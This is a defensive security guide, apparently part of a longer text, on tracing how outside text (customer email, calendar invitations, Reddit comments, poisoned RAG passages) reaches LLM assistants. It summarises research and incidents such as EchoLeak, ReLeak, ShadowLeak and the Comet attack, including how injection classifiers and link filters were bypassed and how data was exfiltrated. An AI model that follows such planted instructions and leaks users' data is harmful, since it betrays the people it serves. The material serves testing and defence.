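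A transformation stops an attacker's text from passing through if its output can only be a number or a choice from a fixed list. *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* (Brauchler) gives the example of a model that reads a product description, which an attacker may have written, and suggests how many to buy. If this model passes a summary of the description to a second, trusted model, the attacker can influence the trusted one. If it passes only a whole number, the worst result is a wrong quantity. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that gathers a month's invoices. A separate model call reads each file and answers only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by supplying a real one.

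Ordinary code has to enforce the restriction by checking the output and rejecting anything that doesn't fit, because a model told to return a number may still return a sentence. Brauchler advises against using another model for this check, since an attacker could manipulate it in the same way. If the model chooses from a list of product names that suppliers write, its output is still supplier-written text.

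Cutting a path still leaves the attacker some influence. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A choice among eight ticket categories carries at most three bits, far too few to spell out an instruction. But a customer who gets a complaint into the "safety recall" category may move it to the front of the queue. The team can draw the arrow for a restricted output like this as a dotted line, label it with the worst value an attacker could choose, and leave it out when calculating W.

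The path from an attacker to an input remains even if the text is copied, translated, summarised or shortened to 4,000 characters along the way. Translated instructions can still work as instructions. A good summary should drop irrelevant text, but the model that writes it has to process the attacker's words first, and Cai and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker's meaning survived summarising although none of the exact wording did. Removing HTML may block one way of hiding text but leave others.

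The calculation keeps every path that nobody has shown to be cut, so it overstates what attackers can do. The result is a map on which anyone with an email address can write to everything, which doesn't help testers decide what to test first. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports a similar problem in running agents, where the label on the context can quickly become too restrictive as it passes through model calls. Noting the transformations along each route makes the map more informative. In the retailer's case, an email sender controls every word of a message in the mailbox but perhaps only one sentence of a summary.

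### Different fields, different writers

A ticket is one record with many authors, so the calculation is more accurate field by field. Costa and colleagues allow for this in their software, where a label can cover a tool's whole result, a single field or anything in between. For the retailer, the fields of a ticket might look like this:

| Field | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Message, subject line, attachment file names | The sender |
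| Customer name | The sender, if the help desk copies it from the email's display name |
| Internal note | Support staff, and anyone whose words they paste in |
| Category | The model, from a list of eight that code enforces |
| Order total | The payment system, as a number |

The sender of an email ticket can usually type anything as the customer name. This input is the easiest to misclassify because it looks like account data, which it may be for portal tickets.

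Field-level detail can also help the team find a fix. If the nightly job copied only the category and the internal note, E would lose its automatic route to the knowledge store. It might keep a slower one, because support staff often paste customers' words into notes. Reading fifty real notes would show the team roughly how often that happens.

### Moderation and approval queues

If a company says that nothing enters its knowledge store without approval, the first step is to check whether that is true in practice. *LLM-Augmented Knowledge Base Construction For Root Cause Analysis* (2026), for instance, describes a system that builds a knowledge base from resolved support tickets and internal documents, with human validation optional.

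Where reviewers do check each item, the protection depends on what they can see and how long they have. A review page may show the formatted text and hide a comment that the model will read. It may also show instructions that a reviewer can't understand without translating, decoding or reconstructing them, which is a category in the classification of prompt injections in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions in confirmation prompts, and reviewers working through a queue are likely to do the same. If the invented retailer closes 600 tickets a day and one reviewer has four hours for them, each summary gets 24 seconds.

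Automatic moderation is also difficult because, as Brauchler observes, an input can be in both the safe and the dangerous class. A message can be a genuine complaint about a lamp and also contain an instruction, so a filter that recognises real complaints would let it through.

The writer class therefore stays in the set after approval, with a note such as "E, through review". The note should record whether reviewers see the same text that the model receives, whether a later edit needs a new approval, and what happens to items that nobody reviews in time. A stricter process could justify removing the class. For example, if reviewers write each knowledge article in their own words from the facts of the case, their text replaces the customer's, although a hurried reviewer may go back to pasting the customer's text.

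### Compromised accounts of trusted writers

An attacker who steals an editor's password can write whatever the editor can. To account for this, it is better to run the calculation once with accounts working as intended, and then work out separately what an attacker could write by stealing each trusted account, than to add "anyone on the internet" to every set, which would make all the sets the same.

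In the retailer's case, a support employee's account gives access to the help desk, the summaries and the knowledge store. An editor's account gives access to the policy documents and the knowledge store. Email senders can already write to the knowledge store, but stealing the editor's account gives an outsider much better control, because they can choose the exact wording of a policy and no model summarises it on the way. With the service account's credentials, an attacker can do the same directly in the store, possibly in a way that looks like the normal nightly job.

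Such a write may leave no trace in the AI application's own logs. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) note in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* that an attacker can modify a document in a knowledge base directly, outside the application, so investigators can observe only the later retrieval. The team should therefore ask whether the store keeps its own record of changes, and whether anyone would notice the service account writing at an unusual time.

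### Marker tests

The calculation gives possible routes, and a marker test can check whether text travels along one of them. The tester first gets written permission from the owners of all systems along the route and checks the terms of any hosted service. For a route between tenants, the tester also needs the provider's agreement and should use two of their own accounts. Someone in support should know about the test too, or an employee may waste time searching for an order that doesn't exist.

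A random marker string is easy to search for, but a model that summarises tickets may well drop it as noise. An invented product name with a number is more likely to be kept. After checking that the name "Ostrivane 83617" doesn't already appear in any of the data stores, the tester might write from a new outside address to ask whether the retailer sells spare shades for that lamp. The message contains no instruction to the model. Each route and field gets a different number, so that a match identifies where the text came in. Placing the marker from an administrator's account would prove little, because it might bypass the spam filter and forms that an outsider has to go through.

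The tester then waits for the marker to arrive, which in the retailer's case can't happen until someone has closed the ticket, the model has summarised it and the nightly job has run. The search returns passages close in meaning to the question, so the tester next asks the assistant an ordinary question about shades for that lamp. The tester then looks for both the name and the number in the recorded context windows of all model calls, not just in the assistant's answer.

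The tester should check beforehand that the recordings contain retrieved text. In Cai, Kim and Liu's main example, a research assistant used a poisoned file from its knowledge base. The log recorded the research plan, links to web pages and requests to the model's provider, but not the function call that loaded the file. Even after the analyst used the log to narrow the search, 1,518 function calls in the source code remained candidates. A control marker can help detect such gaps. The tester has an editor put a second marker in a policy document and asks about that as well. If neither marker appears in the recordings, the fault may be in the recording or the search.

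Cleaning up means removing more than the original email, because copies may remain in the ticket, the summary, the knowledge store, the assistant's memory, caches and logs. The tester deletes what the owners agree to delete, repeats the question to confirm that the marker is gone, and gives the owners a list of any remaining copies, such as those in backups.

A positive result shows that text from that writer class can reach the model through that route, but not that the model would act on it. A negative result is harder to interpret. A spam filter may have blocked the message because the tester's address was new, and would accept one from an older address. The nightly job may have failed, or the search may have ranked five other passages higher. The summary may have kept the substance of the customer's message but dropped the marker, so a search for the marker finds nothing even though the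 message influenced the summary. Looking for the marker in each store along the route usually shows where it stopped, and reading the summary catches rewording.

Tests can also miss by chance. If one in ten such messages reaches the model, ten independent tests will all miss about 35% of the time, so a negative result shouldn't remove a class from W(v). The team can record how many times it tried, by which route and on what dates. To remove the class, the team needs a reason why the text cannot arrive, such as code that accepts only a number.

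### Evidence grades

Some of the arrows in a finished diagram come from tests and others from a remark in a meeting. Three grades keep them apart:

- **Assumed:** someone thinks it is so, or it is usual for this kind of system, but nobody has checked.
- **Documented:** current settings, code or the vendor's documentation state it.
- **Observed:** someone has seen the text arrive, in a marker test or a recording, and has noted the date.

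Each direct writer and each arrow gets its own grade, and a path is only as well established as its weakest part. The path from an email sender to the retailer's knowledge store might start out like this:

| Part of the path | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can email the shared mailbox | Message from a fresh outside address arrived | Observed |
| The mailbox feeds the help desk | Import settings | Documented |
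| The help desk feeds the summaries | Recorded context window of the summarising model | Observed |
| Summaries feed the knowledge store | A developer's recollection | Assumed |

The whole path is "assumed" because no one has checked the last arrow. If a marker in an outside email reached the knowledge store, all four parts would become "observed". A path like this is a good choice for a tester who has time for only one marker test, since one result can settle several doubtful arrows.

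The team should demand more evidence for a cut than for an arrow. It should keep an assumed arrow in the calculation until somebody disproves it, but count a cut only after somebody has read the code that enforces it. Treating an open path as closed could leave an attack route untested, while the opposite mistake usually adds a few hours of testing.

Grades also go out of date. When a connector, import job or permission group changes, earlier observations are no longer current, and the team has to check the new settings or test again.

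The team can now use the grades to complete the inventory's last column. For the retailer's ticket message, "Customer; others to trace" becomes "anyone with an email address (documented); registered customers (documented); support staff (assumed)". The first entry is graded no higher than "documented" because nobody has yet checked whether the tester's message, which reached the mailbox, also reached the help desk.

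## Knowledge stores built from customer email

Before a RAG assistant can use an email, software filters the message, extracts its text, splits the text into passages and indexes each passage with its embedding. A search then returns the *k* passages closest to an employee's question, where *k* is often small, such as 5. Text from outside senders can be lost at any step, so the team asks whether it gets through each one.

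| Step | What to ask | What can drop outside text | What can preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which filters run before indexing? Does the connector read the junk folder? | Spam filters; classifiers that look for prompt injection | A sender with a good reputation; a message without links or malware |
| Parsing | Which body, headers and attachments does the parser keep? | Removal of HTML; attachments it can't open | Plain-text bodies; quoted replies; file names |
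| Splitting | How long is a passage? How many can one message produce? | A cut through the middle of an instruction; a cap on passages | Overlapping passages; very long messages |
| Embedding | Which model computes the embeddings, and what is its length limit? | Rejection of overlong passages | Storage of text beyond the limit |
| Indexing | How often does the index update? What does it record about the sender? | Removal of duplicates and old mail | Copies that outlast the email |
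| Retrieval | What is *k*? Does the search also use dates or keywords? | Passages that rank higher | Few good passages on the topic; a search by date |
| Insertion | Does the application add the passage or the whole email? | A length limit; a minimum score | Adding the whole email when one passage matches |

An assistant that opens a mailbox directly through a tool skips the middle steps in this table, and incoming emails may reach the model within seconds of arriving.

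### What the parser keeps

An email often contains two versions of its body, one in HTML and one in plain text, and they don't have to match. IEEE Spectrum describes recent attacks in which the two were completely different. The mail program displayed the HTML, while the plain text contained a prompt injection that an AI system could read. A parser that discards the HTML to remove hidden text would keep this injection.

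When an employee replies to a customer, the mail program usually copies the customer's message below the reply. A company that indexes only mail from its own staff therefore also indexes customers' words, under an employee's name. Some pipelines split each email into passages and copy the subject line into every passage so that each makes sense on its own. This puts text written by the sender in all of them. If the pipeline doesn't also copy the sender's address, later passages of an outside email look like company text.

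Because embedding models have length limits, a language model may also read text that had no effect on a passage's ranking. Contriever, a common embedding model, accepts at most 512 tokens (Chang, Bao and colleagues, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, 2026). If a passage is longer, the software may compute the embedding from only the first 512 tokens but store the whole passage and insert it into the prompt.

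A tester can answer most of these questions with a single email. The tester puts a different marker in the HTML body, the plain-text body, the subject line, the attachment's filename and the attachment's contents, then checks which markers appear in the index.

### Sender reputation

Many mail filters rely partly on the past behaviour of the sender's domain. On October 7, 2026, the security firm Barracuda described a phishing email that benefited from this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the message came from a public-sector domain, carried a trusted spam confidence score and had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields, so it looked like internal correspondence. It gave the human reader a password-protected attachment and its password. It also contained hidden text for an AI assistant, which might then present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

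A domain's reputation is based on its earlier mail, so it doesn't identify who sent a new message. Whoever wrote it may have stolen an account or forged an address. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the sample shows that such mail exists and can pass a reputation filter, but not how often a company should expect it.

Restricting the index to internal senders leaves a similar gap. Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes a Barracuda simulation in which the attacker took over an employee's account and used it to email the chief executive a link. The executive clicked it, and the attacker eventually redirected a payment of $247,500. An index of internal mail would also have accepted the message.

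Larger figures exist for hidden text in general. LineaEDP's *Phishing* reports that Barracuda found over a million retail-themed phishing emails padded with harmless text that recipients couldn't see. The padding was meant to get past spam filters, so this number is not an estimate of attacks on assistants. It is also unclear how well the padding works on AI-based filters. The email security company Sublime Security described one phishing email that hid a whole romance novel. It saw a few dozen distinct cases of the trick in a single week but did not see it succeed, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*.

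Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters before text reaches an AI system. This is worth doing, and the team can verify it in the parser's code, but it has no effect on instructions written in ordinary visible sentences.

### How the search ranks passages

Most embedding searches compare a question with a passage by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction. For a question **q** and a passage **d**,

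sim(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

This example uses embeddings of three numbers, although real ones have hundreds. Suppose the invented retailer's knowledge store contains four passages, and employees ask two questions. The question about returning damaged goods has the vector (2, 2, 1), and the one about lamp shades has the vector (0, 0, 1).

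| Passage | Vector | Similarity to returns question | Similarity to lamp question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to damaged goods | (1, 2, 1) | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Returns policy | (2, 1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Summary of an old complaint | (0, 2, 1) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Outside email about lamp shades | (0, 1, 2) | 0.60 | 0.89 |

For the outside email and the returns question, the calculation is (2×0 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3 × √5) = 4 / 6.71 ≈ 0.60. If the application retrieves two passages, the model receives the guide and the policy but not the email. The email could stay in the store for years without being retrieved if employees only ask about returns, but the first question about lamp shades would put it at the top of the list.

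Every question employees ask is another chance to retrieve a stored hostile email. Suppose one question in 500 retrieves it, and employees ask 300 questions a day. If the questions are independent, the chance that at least one retrieves the email within five days is 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. An email that isn't retrieved by a tester's three questions may therefore still enter the model's context window by the end of the week.

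### Experiments on planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were among the first to study how an attacker could corrupt such a store. They set out two conditions for a planted text: the search must return it for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and, when used as context, it must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no false answer. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition.

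In one test, a simulated attacker added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's intended false answer to 97% of the chosen questions. The attacker could not read the store or query the model or search system. A second version assumed access to the search model's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a publicly available model. In both versions, the attacker knew the exact question in advance and could place text in the store.

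Those last two assumptions are fairly easy to meet in a store built from customer email. Anyone can send five emails and guess that a shop's staff will ask about returns. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks. The planted texts in PoisonedRAG were false statements rather than instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions could miss them.

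#### Retrieval under ordinary questions

Many studies of indirect prompt injection place the hostile text directly in the context window. Chang and colleagues tested whether retrieval would put it there. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one hostile text per question. When the hostile text was only an instruction, with no text to match the question, it never appeared among the top five results.

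They then put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction. Software generated many candidate strings, kept those that brought the text's embedding closest to the question's, and repeated the process. In seven collections, five to ten tokens were enough for the search to return the hostile text almost every time. In two harder collections, with about 15 tokens, the search typically returned it more than 80% of the time. Preparing a string for one question cost $0.21 with an OpenAI embedding model.

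The attack's success depended on how well the clean documents matched the question, with no visible effect from the size of the collection. The match was measured by the similarity of the fifth-best clean document, which averaged about 0.64 in the collection where the attack always worked. In a harder collection, it averaged 0.75 for questions on which the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 for those on which it failed. A company's store is therefore most exposed on subjects that its own documents barely cover. The team can find some of these subjects by running common employee questions and noting where even the best results are weak.

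The researchers also tested a mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of real emails from a collapsed energy company. Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten questions from one user's emails, and the attacker sent one email per question. The search returned the planted email for at least 98% of the questions in every task, even though the agents often reworded the questions before searching. When the attacker instead just repeated the user's question at the start of the email, the rate fell to 56% in one task.

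The effect of a retrieved email varied far more. GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 2–4% of trials as a single agent, but in up to 80% as part of a multi-agent system. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code never saw the original email and treated the code as coming from another agent it trusted. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist injected instructions much better. This doesn't affect the retrieval results, because the search runs before the model reads the planted email.

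The retrieval rates call for caution because the attacker in the experiments could use the same embedding model as the target. When the researchers prepared strings with a small open model and tested them on OpenAI's, the search returned the text only 10% of the time, although strings prepared with OpenAI's model worked on other models 74% of the time on average. The researchers did not test hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, or reranking, in which another model reorders the results. They also added the text directly to the collection, so the experiments don't cover spam filters or parsers.

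Chang and colleagues criticise earlier tests in which the user asks about the latest email, because such a request guarantees that the malicious email is retrieved. This criticism is fair for a test that claims to cover all RAG systems. But users of a mailbox assistant routinely ask it to "summarise today's mail", and that request retrieves any hostile email that arrived that day.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which has the identifier CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company's disclosure, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), gives the data path:

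```
outside email --> mailbox --> search --> context window --> image link in answer

^                      |
company files, chats, other mail --------------+                      v

user's browser

|

v
                                      attacker's server <-- Microsoft Teams service
```

Anyone could send the email. Microsoft used a classifier to block prompt injections, but it missed this one because the email never mentioned AI and addressed its instructions to the employee who received it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could return a passage from the email alongside company data. The model then put some of that data in the address of an image. Microsoft removed most outside links from answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser fetched the image automatically, and a Teams service on Microsoft's list of permitted addresses relayed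 the request, including the data, to the attacker's server.

The researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not tune the text to it. They sent one long email with separate parts on many workplace subjects, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each part. They assumed Copilot would split the email into passages that could each match a different question. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but they did not publish a retrieval rate. This is consistent with the finding that bare instructions are never retrieved, because each part of the email began with the subject of a likely question.

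"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click anything, but the attack still required the victim to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

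Aim Security has published conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, the company's product page, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and states that organisations can configure Copilot not to read external email. A team that relies on such a setting should test it by emailing a marker from an outside account and checking that Copilot can't find it.

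### Later attacks through email

Exploiting an older flaw in the same product required the victim to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email that made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in that link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak required no click, and researchers have since found other ways to extract the data.

On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs, which includes Aim Security's former research team, published three more zero-click chains under the name ReLeak. All three begin with an outside email that Copilot processes during a normal request, and Microsoft's protections against prompt injection failed to stop them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. They differ in how the data leaves:

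| Identifier | How the data left | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | Bing fetched an image whose address contained the data | November 15 |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background software opened links in a document that Copilot had created | November 11 |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server despite network restrictions | September 17 |

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the document route could send data after the chat had ended. It also dates the researchers' reports to between July 29 and August 20, so the last flaw patched stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "campaign", but Cato knew of no affected customers.

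Each patch blocked a way for data to leave, but outside email could still reach Copilot. The arrow from "anyone with an email address" to the context window therefore stays on the data-flow map after a vendor announces a fix, unless the vendor has also stopped the assistant from reading outside email.

Other assistants have had the same kind of path. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with visually hidden instructions reached ChatGPT's Deep Research agent through a connected Gmail account. The agent then sent inbox data to the attacker. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, it could be missing from the user's browser records and from the security monitoring on the company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

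One mailbox can also feed several assistants that behave differently. Permiso Security tested crafted emails on three Copilot interfaces: Outlook's summary feature, the Copilot pane in Outlook and Copilot in Teams. Teams was the most susceptible, and some attempts were refused or had no effect, according to Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026). The team should give each interface its own row in the inventory, since an attack that fails in one may still work in another.

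Attacks that steal email can start outside the mailbox. The SearchLeak attack exploited another Copilot flaw from 2026 and began when the victim clicked a crafted link that made Copilot search the mailbox, as SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes. A map of that attack would show the mailbox as the data at risk and the link's author as the writer.

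### Calendar invitations

Calendar invitations can carry text from outsiders, but they may never pass through the company's email index. In January 2026, the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini that an attacker could exploit by sending the target an invitation with instructions in the event's description. When the target asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini summarised the private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the target a harmless answer. The Hacker News reported that the attacker could see the new event in many company configurations. Google has since fixed the flaw.

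The attacker only had to choose the event's date, not win a similarity ranking, because a question about Tuesday concerns every event on Tuesday. TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* lists titles, descriptions, times and attendee details as the fields that Gemini reads automatically. An outside organiser controls the title and description, and can enter any name for some attendees.

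For a calendar, the team asks whether an invitation appears before the recipient accepts it, whether declining it removes it from what the assistant reads, and who can see events that the assistant creates. The last question matters because an event the assistant creates is also a future input. Its text can return to the context window whenever somebody asks about that date.

### Choices in building the store

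A company that builds its own assistant on customer email decides how much mail to index and who can search it. Outsiders can write to the mailbox whatever the company decides, but these decisions affect how many users each message can reach through the assistant.

If each employee has a separate store, an outside email can influence answers only for the people who received it. In a shared store, it can influence answers for anyone who asks about its subject, including employees who never deal with customers. The data at risk also differs. A personal assistant may retrieve the email alongside anything its user can read, which is a lot if the user is a finance director. A shared store of support mail contains messages from different customers, so one customer's email could lead the model to reveal another customer's address.

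The contents of each store are also worth examining because they affect how high an outsider's text ranks. A personal mailbox may contain only two or three good passages on a subject, which leaves room in the top five for an outsider's text. In a shared store, well-written policies are more likely to outrank that text on policy questions, but they help little on subjects they don't cover.

The company can also choose whether to index all mail or only reviewed extracts, such as short articles that employees write from past correspondence. Extracts take staff time and carry the risks of any approval queue, but they prevent one sender from filling the index, because a long email that would otherwise become 40 passages becomes at most one article. A company that indexes everything can cap the number of passages per message, though an attacker can then send more messages. It can also keep customer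 mail in a separate index that the assistant searches only when an employee asks about a particular customer, so that general questions about company policy never retrieve it. The same precaution applies to mail that the help desk turns into tickets.

A connector that reads the whole mailbox may include the junk folder, in which case the spam filter protects employees but not the assistant. Some mail systems also move a message to junk hours after delivery, once they identify it as malicious, and the indexing job may already have copied it. The team can test whether junk mail is searchable by moving a marked email to junk and searching for it after the next index update.

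Leaving attachments out of the index removes a large amount of outside text, but it also removes invoices and order forms that employees may need. If the company indexes attachments, the inventory should list the file types, whether the parser reads text in images, and whether it opens archives and emails attached to other emails. A parser probably couldn't have read the password-protected file in Barracuda's sample, but the hidden text was in the message itself.

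Deleting an email from the mailbox may leave its passages in the index. Some connectors pass deletions on at the next update, while others only add and change records. To remove a hostile email from the index, the company has to find every passage that came from it, which is easy if the index stores a message identifier with each one. Storing the sender's address as well lets staff remove everything from one sender at once. Without either, staff may have to rebuild the index from mail they have already cleaned, or search for the email's wording, which can miss passages that a model has summarised.

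## Public web pages and search indexes

To reach an assistant that reads the web, an attacker only needs to put text on a page that the assistant will retrieve. Web text enters a context window by three routes. The application can ask a search provider for results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). It can download a page when the model requests it. Or it can search a stored crawl, which is a collection of pages downloaded earlier. Many assistants use more than one route, and each route needs its own row in the inventory.

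| Route | Who can write | How soon a change appears | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and snippets | Anyone whose page the provider indexes | After the provider's next visit to the page, perhaps hours or weeks later | Only what the application logs |
| Page fetched live | Anyone who can edit the page, and whoever runs the server | Immediately, apart from caches | Only what the application saves |
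| Stored crawl | Anyone who could edit the page when the crawler visited | At the next crawl | The stored copy, usually with a date |

If the application logged only a page's address, an investigator who opens the page after an incident may see different text. The server may also have recognised the AI agent's request and sent it a page that no human visitor gets. For live pages, the team should check that the application saves the text it received, the time, and the final address after any redirects. A stored crawl provides better evidence, but it also keeps an attacker's text after the original site has removed it.

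### How far a snippet can carry text

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested whether a snippet of about 25 words can influence three open-source research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17–23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from eight platforms where users write the content, most often Reddit. The same pages recurred across questions, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker can therefore run a few searches, note which page keeps appearing and add a comment there, without knowing what anyone will ask.

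The researchers put software between the agents and the search service, and posted nothing on the real web. For each topic, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page. One agent, STORM, retrieved the altered snippet in 76% of runs, and its report mentioned the invented name in 49% of those, or 37% of all runs. The overall figures for the other two agents were 31% and 22%. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and a newer model may be harder to manipulate this way. A company can use the same method in a test environment to see how its own assistant handles altered search results.

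Reddit blocks simple downloads, so these agents could read its threads only through snippets. A tester who asks an assistant to open a Reddit page and sees an error could wrongly conclude that Reddit users cannot write to the context window. The researchers also tested full archived threads with about 130 words added at the end. The added text made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but when an agent retrieved it, the report mentioned the invented name 30–53% of the time.

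Commercial products differ in how much they rely on user-written content. For the same questions, such content made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's product. These figures exclude any pages the agents read but did not cite.

### Approved domains and unapproved writers

Companies often limit a browsing assistant to a list of approved domains. The list controls which sites the assistant visits, but people other than a site's owner may write some of its content. Customers write the reviews on a shop's site, employers write the advertisements on a job board, and a newspaper may let any registered reader comment below an article.

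In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated in *Agentic Browser Security* how an attacker with no control over Reddit could use a comment there to take over a user's account with Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

The attacker hid instructions in the comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. A user who was logged in to Gmail opened the post and clicked the button to summarise the page. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. With no further action from the user, the assistant then looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read it in Gmail and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment.

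```
Reddit commenter --> Reddit post --> Comet's context window <-- Perplexity account, Gmail

|

v
                     Reddit reply --> attacker reads it
```

Reddit was both the source of the instructions and the channel through which the data left. An allowlist containing Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity could have permitted almost every step. The possible exception was the step that used a variant spelling of Perplexity's address, which a strict comparison of names might have rejected.

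Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on August 13, but Chaikin and Sahib later added a note to their article saying that further testing had shown it was not.

A list of blocked domains has the opposite weakness, because it misses publicly writable sites that nobody thought of. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight user-content platforms for one agent, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a quality score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They describe blocking as harmful to quality. The measured loss is very small, but they argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would barely change if the reports lost first-hand experience. Their concern seems valid for restaurant tips, but much less so for an assistant that looks up tax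 rules. Blocking those eight platforms would still let in niche forums and comments on other sites.

### Pages that change after somebody checks them

Even a page with a single trustworthy author can change hands. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply this can happen. It examined large image datasets published as lists of web addresses with captions. People training models downloaded the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the lists were compiled.

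Some of the domains had since expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a collection of about 400 million. A newer collection was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year gathering it. The researchers bought a few expired domains from each collection and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They served no images and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack before.

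The researchers also found a weakness in stored copies of Wikipedia. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia also publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and its software copied the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before the software copied it, and the snapshot would keep the change permanently even if editors soon undid it on the live site. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that this could have worked for 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to reduce the figure.

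These attacks targeted training, in which planted data changes the model itself. An assistant that reads pages while answering has the same weakness, because a page can change between being checked and being used. If an employee approves a supplier's page in March and the assistant downloads it again in October, the approval covers only the March text. If a company crawls its suppliers' sites every Sunday at midnight, an attacker can also time a short-lived edit to coincide with the crawl.

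Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash with each address, so that software can reject a download that doesn't match. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Six of the collections adopted this, but the check also rejects a lot of harmless material. Of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. Even resizing an image changes its hash. The problem would be worse for web pages, since a new date or advertisement changes the hash of the whole page. Hashing only the extracted text that the model will read should cause fewer false alarms.

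The researchers suggested waiting before including new edits in a snapshot. They estimated that English Wikipedia's editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. A company that crawls publicly edited pages could hold new text for a day and index it only if it is still on the live page.

### The 2026 count of instructions on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues measured how often web pages already contain instructions for AI systems. They analyzed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, because a crawler that follows links can miss unlinked pages.

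A search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly by grouping similar ones and labelling each group as a whole, and confirmed 15,387 instances of prompt injection on 11,722 pages. Most were copies of one another, and 54 sentence patterns accounted for 95% of them.

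The Common Crawl part contained 12,075 of these instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The researchers recorded who had placed each one:

| Who placed the text | Instances | Share of instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
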